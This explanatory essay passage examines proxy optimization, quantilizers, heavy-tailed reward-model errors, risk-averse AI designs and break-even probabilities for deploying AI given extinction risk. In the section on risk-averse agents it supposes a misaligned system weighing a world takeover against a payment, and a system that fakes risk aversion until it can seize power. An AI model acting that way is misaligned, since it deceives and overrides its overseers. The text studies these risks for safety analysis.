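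The same incentive can destroy beauty. Suppose the optimizer has 20 units of resources. Spending r units on happiness produces log₂(r) of it, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The remaining units produce log₂(20 − r) of beauty. The proxy is 1 if happiness reaches 4, and 0 otherwise.

| Resources spent on happiness | Chance that happiness reaches 4 | Beauty | Average true utility |
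|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 18 | 95.5% | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19.5 | 99.78% | −1 | 3.29 |
| 19.99 | 99.934% | −6.6 | −2.3 |
| almost 20 | 99.936% | −100 | −95.7 |

Between the last two rows, the optimizer sacrifices 93 units of true utility to raise its chance of success by 0.002 percentage points.

A cap does limit what a machine would risk for extra certainty. If its chance of success is already 99.9%, nothing can add more than 0.001 to its expected utility, so it should reject any plan that carries more than a 0.1% risk of losing everything. Seizing resources from people who might switch it off could easily exceed that risk. This reply does not apply when the machine can take the resources safely, as in the table.

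Another reply is to build a satisficer, a machine that accepts any plan that is good enough. If a 95% chance is good enough, spending 18 units on happiness qualifies, but so does spending almost 20. A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that further specifies how to choose among good-enough plans. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer limited to trusted actions.

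Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction q can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of an action that the proxy leaves out, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01. Suppose one trusted action in a million causes a disaster that costs 1 million, and the others cost nothing, so the expected cost under the trusted distribution is 1. If the disastrous action has the highest proxy score, a maximizer is certain to choose it. The quantilizer chooses it with a probability of one in 10,000, so its expected cost is 100.

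A quantilizer also does well on the earlier proxy with a narrow spike next to the worst state. The strongest optimizer reduced expected human value to 0.001 on that proxy. A 0.01-quantilizer drawing from the uniform distribution has at most a 0.003% chance of landing in the spike, and its expected human value is about 0.995. Because of results like these, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* favors designs that limit optimization. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximizer if doing so is rare enough under the trusted distribution.

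### When the guarantee is empty

The guarantee limits the expected cost to a hundred times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. If costs have no limit, the expected cost under that distribution can be infinite, as in a St Petersburg game with harms in place of prizes, and the guarantee then rules nothing out.

A lower bound on true utility rules this out by limiting the cost of any action to some number M. The guarantee then adds information only if the trusted distribution's expected cost is below qM. If M is 1 million and q is 0.01, that threshold is 10,000. Above it, the guarantee allows an expected cost of over 1 million, which the bound on utility already excludes. A lower bound isn't strictly necessary, since expected cost can be finite without one if great harms are rare enough.

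The omitted part of utility can also be positive, and then an upper bound matters more. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes only that the omitted part isn't too bad on average when people demonstrate the task. Suppose half the demonstrated actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and half have an unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 1/2 might choose only from the harmful half. If benefits have no upper limit, rare benefits can offset any amount of harm in the average, and the quantilizer may miss all of those benefits.

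Carey proves that when the omitted part is unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the omitted part has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or maximizing the proxy. Maximization can do well in this case because the omitted part can cause only a limited loss. The quantilizer's guarantee is best when the omitted part has an upper limit but no lower one.

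In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks, systems trained to maximize a proxy scored well on it and badly on the true objective. Quantilizers did better than these maximizers on all three tasks, but a quantilizer (with q = 0.01) substantially beat plain imitation only on a hopping task, where the proxy was how far a simulated robot leaned forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

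Repeated choices weaken the protection further. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each with a trusted probability of one in 1,000. If the machine quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01, each probability can rise to one in 10, which would raise the chance of disaster from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Choosing a whole plan at once would avoid this, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

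### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, uses a looser limit than a quantilizer. Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to earn high rewards while penalizing it for departing from its original behavior. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence,

Σ P(a) log(P(a)/D(a))

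where D gives the original probabilities and P the new ones. This is the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities change. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. But a low average doesn't prevent a few probabilities from rising by enormous factors.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how this can defeat the penalty. They write the reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose this probability is 1/t³. A chatbot could raise its chance of an error above 1 million from 10^−18 to 10^−5, which would add at least about 10 to its average reward with a divergence of only about 0.0003. It could get the same gain from larger errors with even less divergence. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain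 would require a divergence of about 10, however large the errors were.

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and true utility is not, average reward can rise without limit while average true utility ends up no higher than the original chatbot's. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies with this result exist, but they don't prove that training will find them.

They get a similar result for a simpler kind of optimization, which selects outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true utility returns to its starting level if true utility has a finite mean, the error is independent of true utility, and the error's tail is sufficiently regular and much heavier than utility's. For example, suppose true utility is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for t of at least 1. Selecting rewards of at least 2 raises average utility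 from 0 to 0.8. The average falls to 0.2 with a threshold of 10 and to 0.02 with a threshold of 100, because nearly every selected outcome then passes the threshold because of its error rather than its utility.

Selection can't lower average true utility in this model because, when the error is independent, outcomes with higher utility are at least as likely to pass any threshold. "Catastrophic" here means optimization ends up achieving nothing, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem optimization leaves people worse off than before.

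The result for KL divergence doesn't rule out a fall in true utility, but a lower bound on true utility limits how large the fall can be. Suppose the responses with rewards above 1 million are also disasters. If utility always lies between 0 and 1, giving them a probability of one in 100,000 lowers average utility by at most 0.00001. If their utility is below −10^12, the same probability lowers the average by about 10 million or more.

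Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization can raise true utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper bound. This result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but it varies only when utility is close to its mean. The highest rewards then go to outcomes of about average utility, and optimization again fails to raise true utility.

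Capping each reward prevents the problem with heavy tails, because no rare response can then raise the average by much. Capping the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because a chatbot can reach the cap through very rare, enormous errors, and the penalty then favors leaving the rest of its behavior as it was before training. Caps can also distort an accurate reward. If a trading system's reward can't fall below some limit, all losses past that limit get the same reward, and the system has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss over a merely large one.

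Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for responses with extreme rewards. Giving the highest-reward response 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while producing a divergence of more than 13. Yet earlier experiments had found that true performance declines when training optimizes a reward model too strongly. Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to errors that depend on utility.

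### The case for a limit on optimization

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes later mathematical work in which true utility does fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that, for some distributions, selecting ever higher proxy scores drives expected true utility to minus infinity. That result requires true utility to have no lower bound, but bounded utility can also decline as optimization continues. In the cases studied, the outcome depends mainly on whether the proxy's error has a heavier tail than true utility.

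Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can check this for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down everything people want from it. Developers therefore can't know in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. They also can't rely on a well-chosen objective, capped or not, because with limited data and imperfect training, the system won't pursue exactly that objective. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, which they could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

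That is a good reason to leave a safety margin, but the same ignorance makes it hard to decide how large it should be. The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so the claim that harmful optimization is the plausible default also depends on a judgment about which distributions resemble real systems.

### Risk-averse agents

A different proposal is to limit how much a machine wants resources. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AI systems to approximate the utility function

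u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Utility never exceeds 1, so even control of the universe is worth at most 1. With α = 0.01, the system prefers $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100.

Suppose such a system has goals its developers didn't intend, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world if it tries and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment if it cooperates. It gets nothing if the takeover fails or the payment doesn't arrive. A payment of $394 would make it cooperate, because 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) is slightly more than 0.5. A system that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98% of the universe's resources, because 0.5/0.51 is about 0.98. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would have to be about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable.

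The deal works only if the system considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. If it is 99.9% sure that a takeover would succeed and 99% sure of being paid, no payment is large enough, and Bostrom's worry about the pursuit of certainty applies again. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope to make deals with earlier, less confident systems, which could then help align the more powerful ones.

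The utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, so it also produces extreme caution about losses. In one test question, a system with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. With α = 0.01, the system should choose the first, giving up about $665,000 in expected winnings to reduce the chance of losing everything by 8 percentage points.

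Thornley and MacAskill warn that a system that was risk-averse about human welfare in the same way might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a tiny risk of something worse. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare, and prefer systems that follow instructions within constraints. Risk aversion also doesn't add what an incomplete objective leaves out. An optimizer that is certain what its actions will do will still reduce beauty to its minimum, as it did with the logistic proxy.

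In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organization, a co-author of the proposal points out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility, and says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model was trained to be risk-averse on low-stakes gambles, its risk aversion carried over, imperfectly, to astronomical stakes.

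Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to behave like a character whose written description included the utility function. They then changed the format of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words. For two of the models, the best character-trained version chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. For the other two, direct training did as well or better, and one of the character-trained models was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. All four also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

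These tests use hypothetical gambles. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that developers can't safely train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, and that an ambitious system might fake risk aversion until it had such an opportunity.

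## Whether a finite worst case changes decisions about AI

People who can neither complete an AI system's objective nor reliably limit the system still have to decide whether to deploy it. Under expected utility theory, the decision depends on how much they could gain, how much they could lose and how likely each result is. A lower bound on utility limits the possible loss, which seems to make deployment more attractive, but an upper bound also limits the possible gain, and the two together can make a person more cautious.

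### The break-even probability

Suppose that deploying a system raises true utility by G if its objective is right and lowers it by L if its objective is incomplete, with both measured from the status quo. If p is the probability that the objective is incomplete, deployment is at least as good as the status quo when

(1 − p)G − pL ≥ 0, or p ≤ G/(G + L)

The break-even probability, G/(G + L), is the highest risk of loss worth taking. It is 50% if the loss is as large as the gain and 1% if the loss is 99 times as large. Because it is a ratio of differences in utility, it does not depend on the scale used to measure utility.

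If utility is u₀ in the status quo and never falls below m, L can't exceed u₀ − m, so the break-even probability is at least G/(G + u₀ − m). For any given gain, then, there is one positive level of risk that is acceptable for every possible outcome. Without a lower bound, L can be arbitrarily large. Each outcome still has some acceptable positive level of risk, but no single positive level is acceptable for all of them. With a gain of 1, for example, a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable only if the loss is at most 999,999.

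In the happiness and beauty example, the world starts at x = y = 3 with a true utility of 6. Suppose a system with the right objective would take the world to the best state, with a utility of 6.64, while a system with the incomplete objective would maximize happiness and cut beauty to its minimum. The table gives the break-even probability both for a true utility equal to x + y and for one equal to the logistic function of that sum.

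| Minimum for beauty | Plain sum | Logistic function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 9.2% |
| −10 | 5.2% | 0.12% |
| −100 | 0.63% | 0.12% |
| −1,000 | 0.064% | 0.12% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.000064% | 0.12% |

More caution is warranted under the logistic function than under the plain sum until the minimum falls to about −546, and less after that. The logistic function starts so close to its upper bound that reaching the best state adds only 0.0012. The loss can't exceed 0.9975, so lowering the minimum further makes no difference.

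Functions with only one bound show the two effects separately. The second function below is the flattened sum from earlier, which equals x + y when x + y is at least 0 and never falls below −1.

| True utility | Bounds | Break-even with a minimum of −100 | Break-even with a minimum of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | none | 0.63% | 0.064% |
| x + y, flattened below 0 | below | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| −exp(−(x + y)) | above | 1 in 3 × 10^44 | less than 1 in 10^435 |
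| logistic function of x + y | above and below | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Knowing that utility is bounded above and below does little to determine the break-even probability. Two other logistic functions from the discussion of proxy loss, s(2(u − 5)) and s(10(u − 6.3)), have the same bounds, but with a minimum of −100, the first gives a break-even probability of 8.6% and the second 95%.

### When a large finite loss is enough

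Any single outcome has a finite utility, whether or not utility is bounded. Physical limits on matter, energy and time also restrict how bad things can get. If beauty can't fall below −100, the plain sum can't fall below about −95.7. A function that matches the sum down to that point and flattens out only below it therefore gives the same break-even probability as the sum, 0.63%.

A very distant lower bound on utility is also little more useful for decisions than no bound. If the worst possible loss is a trillion times the gain, the bound guarantees that a risk is acceptable only when its probability is below about one in a trillion, which is too small a threshold to help with decisions about real systems.

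Some of the best-known arguments for worrying about AI don't depend on an unlimited loss either. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". It describes a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feeling of discovery without caring whether it discovers anything. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that losing any one of several values would make the future worthless, not infinitely bad.

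A product captures this claim, unlike the plain sum, in which happiness keeps its value when beauty is gone. Let true utility be x × y, with the same budget and a minimum of 0 for each attribute. The world starts at 9, and its best state is worth about 11.04. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone cuts beauty to 0, which reduces utility to 0, the lowest possible value. The loss is only 9, but that is all of the world's utility, and the break-even probability is 18%.

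People can disagree about how many human values resemble factors in a product. Consciousness is a plausible case, since happiness that nobody experiences seems worthless. Beauty is less plausible, because a happy world without it would still have some value. The argument also requires an optimizer powerful enough to reshape the whole future, since a weaker one would leave people and other systems free to preserve what it neglected.

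Bostrom's argument about extinction has a similar structure. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, lowering existential risk can justify even a very long delay in developing technology. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, each equally valuable. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is then worth as much as 10 million years of it. This calculation counts extinction as 0, so a lower bound on utility at or below 0 doesn't change the result.

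The argument for delay still holds if utility has an upper bound. If the value of the future levels off after the first few million years, shortening a billion-year future by 10 million years loses almost no value, while extinction still loses nearly all of it. Delay therefore looks even better than it does without the bound. However, the bound reduces how much the present generation should sacrifice for the future, because it makes the future worth less relative to the present.

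### How much extinction risk is worth taking

Economists have calculated break-even probabilities for AI with standard utility functions. In the main model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can adopt an AI that raises the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time risk of killing everyone. Death has a utility of 0. For someone with consumption c, a year of life has a utility of

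ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

where γ is relative risk aversion, and log(c) replaces the second term if γ is 1. The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones chooses it so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, since common estimates put the two at about $250,000 and $40,000. If γ is above 1, ū is the upper bound on the utility of a year. There is no lower bound, but nobody in the model becomes poorer, so this has no effect.

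The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction. In two of the columns, consumption immediately becomes infinite, an extreme version of what some economists call a singularity.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
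| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% figure is easy to check. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Jones's assumptions discount each future year by 2%, half of it for the death rate. Infinite consumption is then worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total, and ordinary growth is worth 350 − 1/0.04 = 325. The gain from AI is 25 and the loss from extinction is 325, so the break-even probability of extinction is 25/(25 + 325), or 7.1%. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction.

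Halving the death rate matters so much because the upper bound applies to each year of life, not to the number of years. With γ = 2, halving it raises the value of the infinite-consumption future from 350 to about 467. As the discount rate approaches 0, the acceptable risk falls to 0 if AI doesn't reduce mortality, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, a low enough discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90% even with γ = 3, because longer lives are then worth much more.

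Jones also has a simpler model in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs, with a 1% risk of extinction each year. The AI is worth running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. This value starts at 6. With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to reach 10, and by then consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years, and consumption rises 57% with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, society should never turn the AI on with either utility function.

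In Chad Jones's model of AI, growth and existential risk, bounded utility makes society cautious because the upper bound makes a wonderful future barely better than ordinary growth, while extinction still loses the whole value of ordinary life. One commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, an online discussion, objected that people with bounded utility naturally won't give up much to achieve wonderful futures or avoid terrible ones. In the model, this is true of wonderful futures but not of extinction.

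Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Stanford GSB's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024) reports his caution that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

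*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a much higher figure, considering only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their death rate at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of its killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

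This calculation values every year equally, but as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He models this with a relative risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life. In a simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years, that lowers the break-even risk only to 93%. But if the utility of T years is 1 − exp(−T/40), which never exceeds 1, the break-even risk is 37%. The upper bound again makes a large difference, while a lower bound makes none, because immediate death is the worst outcome in the calculation.

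Even if the risk is below the break-even level, launching now may not be the best choice, since waiting may make the system safer. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually short, from zero to several years. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If safety hardly improves at all, the best choice can be never to launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In this model, selfish actors should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk.

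### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The shape of utility matters much less for how much people should spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. The figure is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Including one future generation the same size as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

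Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. It is also zero in the baseline case if the initial risk is only 0.1%.

These results all use a relative risk aversion of 2. With the value of a life unchanged, the same formula gives about 18% of GDP for a coefficient of 1 and about 14% for a coefficient of 3. The answers are close even though utility has an upper bound only in the second case. The formula takes the value of a life directly from the choices people make about everyday risks, so it doesn't rely on utility at extreme levels of consumption. The effectiveness of the spending matters far more. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best amount to spend falls to 7.2% of GDP.

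### When the loss is uncertain

Bounds matter more when nobody knows how bad the outcome could be. In that case, L in the break-even formula is the average loss, and under unbounded utility a few extreme possibilities can make up most of it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the minimum for beauty is −100 and a 10% chance that it is −1,000,000. Under the plain sum, the break-even probability is about one in 155,000, almost 1,000 times lower than if the minimum were certain to be −100. Under the logistic function, the break-even probability stays at 0.12%.

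If the probabilities of very low minima shrink too slowly, the average loss under the plain sum is infinite, much as in the dismal theorem, and the break-even probability is 0. A lower bound on utility prevents this.

Leaving the system off could also have an infinite average loss, because a world without it could still face wars, disasters or other technologies with some tiny chance of enormous harm. If the average loss is infinite either way, comparing expected utilities doesn't show which choice is better. Someone whose utility function has no lower bound then needs either a reason to think that the extreme risks of one choice are smaller, or a different way to compare the two.

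### Outcomes worse than extinction

Jones's models leave out any future worse than extinction, such as one in which vast numbers of beings suffer for a very long time. Adding such a future is the simplest way to make a lower bound matter. If extinction has utility 0, a good future has utility 1 and a future of vast suffering has utility −W, then a gamble between the last two is at least as good as extinction when the probability of vast suffering is at most 1/(1 + W).

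If the terrible future is as bad as the good one is good, W is 1 and the limit is 50%. If it is 999 times as bad, the limit is 0.1%. If utility has a lower bound, W has a maximum, so some chance of even the worst future is worth accepting to avoid extinction. Without a lower bound, any chance of suffering, however small, would be worse than certain extinction if the suffering were bad enough.

This affects choices between safety measures too. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% but creates a one-in-a-million chance of a future of vast suffering. If the rest of the probability goes to the good future, the policy is worthwhile only if W is below about 10,000. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about adopting the policy, because one thinks that suffering can't be that much worse than extinction.

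An upper bound on utility made Jones's society cautious about extinction, and the possibility of something much worse would make it far more cautious. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk was 25/350, or 7.1%. If the bad outcome has a utility of −W instead of 0, the utility of death, the acceptable risk becomes 25/(350 + W). It falls to 3.7% if the outcome is as far below death as ordinary growth is above it, to 0.7% if it is ten times as far below, and to less than 0.01% if it is 1,000 times as far below.

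Parfit's comparison of the two Hells supports assigning a very low value to the worst futures, since it suggests that each additional victim matters as much as the last. It doesn't show how likely those futures are. An estimate of extinction risk doesn't show this either, because an AI that had no use for people might kill them without causing lasting suffering.

### Rules that consider only the worst case

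Some decision rules don't use probabilities. One of them, maximin, chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it to conclude that a human who can't predict how the robot will move should switch it off immediately.

The proof considers a robot that raises a proxy attribute at a rate of ε and lowers an unmentioned attribute at a rate of 1/ε. The proxy score improves, so this is a permitted way to optimize. But if ε is small enough, true utility falls no matter how briefly the robot runs. With ε = 0.001, for instance, happiness would rise by 0.001 per unit of time while beauty fell by 1,000.

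This robot destroys far more than it needs to, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsatisfying and unsurprising. They then assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute the proxy omits only to free resources for the proxy. The human can guarantee some improvement by building the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and replacing the proxy before that ranking changes.

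For example, suppose the world starts with happiness at x = 4 and beauty at y = 2, using the whole budget of 20. Extra resources add more utility when spent on beauty, so the human makes beauty the proxy. Reducing happiness to 3.9 lets beauty rise to 2.34, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.24. The human has to intervene by the time both attributes reach 3.32, because after that the robot starts sacrificing too much happiness.

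Neth objects that this strategy requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, when they use proxies precisely because they can't do that. He suggests they could instead watch only whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the optimizer when things get worse. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it works only if the system lets people switch it off. But if it works, it changes the acceptable risk more than a bound on utility would. If people can always stop the optimizer before x + y falls below 5, the break-even probability in the happiness and beauty example is at least 39% for the plain sum and 22% for the logistic function, even if beauty has no minimum.

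Maximin leads to the same choices whether or not utility is bounded, because it uses only the ranking of outcomes. It is also more cautious than most people would accept. Someone following it would reject a system that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the world slightly worse and would otherwise make it much better.

The case for switching the system off also assumes that the status quo is safe. If humanity could go extinct without AI, the worst outcome of switching it off is at least as bad as extinction. Maximin then favors switching it off only if the system could cause something worse than anything that might happen without it. If extinction is the worst outcome either way, maximin favors neither choice.

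Another rule, minimax regret, does depend on the shape of utility. It minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available choice. That shortfall is the loss, L, if one deploys an incomplete objective, and the missed gain, G, if one turns down a correct objective. Under this rule, one therefore deploys only if G is at least as large as L. With a minimum of −100 for beauty, the plain sum gives a possible loss of 101.7 and a gain of 0.64, so one would not deploy. Under the bounded function s(10(u − 6.3)), the loss is 0.05 and the gain is 0.92, so one would deploy.

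### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

Critics sometimes compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging, arguing that both rely on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. Whether the comparison is fair depends first on the probability. Jones cites a survey published in 2024 by Grace and colleagues, who asked more than 2,500 researchers with papers in leading AI venues about existential risk from AI. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%.

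In Bostrom's version of the mugging, Pascal gives the mugger a 10^−16 chance of keeping his promise. A 5% risk is 500 trillion times as large. Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate this risk from, so their answers could be far too high or too low. But even if the true risk were 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the smaller median, it would still be 10 trillion times Pascal's probability.

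The bounded utility function with a limit of 1 million happy days was enough to make Pascal keep his wallet, but it hardly changes the importance of an ordinary chance of death. Suppose a person with 40 happy years left, or about 14,600 days, faces a 5% chance of losing them all. Removing that risk is worth 730 days to someone who values every day equally and about 725 under the bounded function.

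The case for spending money on safety also doesn't require counting astronomical numbers of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. The baseline figure in Jones's spending model counts only people already alive. The model's recommended spending also falls to zero if the risk is small enough and hard to reduce, whereas the mugger in Pascal's mugging can always offset a smaller probability by promising more.

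A critic could reply that an action should be judged by how much it changes the risk, and that one person's effect is tiny. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion will almost certainly make no difference, but with about 8 billion people alive, it saves 0.8 lives on average, without counting future generations. As with voting, the probability is small because one person has only a small share in a large problem. A donor can compare the estimate of 0.8 lives with what the same money would do elsewhere.

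The charge is more serious when an argument does rely on enormous future stakes. Shulman and Thornley observe that one prominent argument based on the value of future generations implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. For that reason, they think democratic governments can't use the argument. If a future could contain 10^40 happy lives and each counted equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 would be worth 10^20 lives, which would outweigh everyone now alive. A low enough upper bound on utility would block that conclusion.

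Futures of vast suffering raise the same problem in reverse. The survey's estimates can't be used to answer the charge here, because a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe is little evidence about the chance of something far worse than extinction. Someone who puts that chance at one in 10^20, and lets it decide their choices because the suffering could be large enough, is reasoning just as Pascal does when he hands over his wallet. In this case, a high enough lower bound on utility would change the decision.
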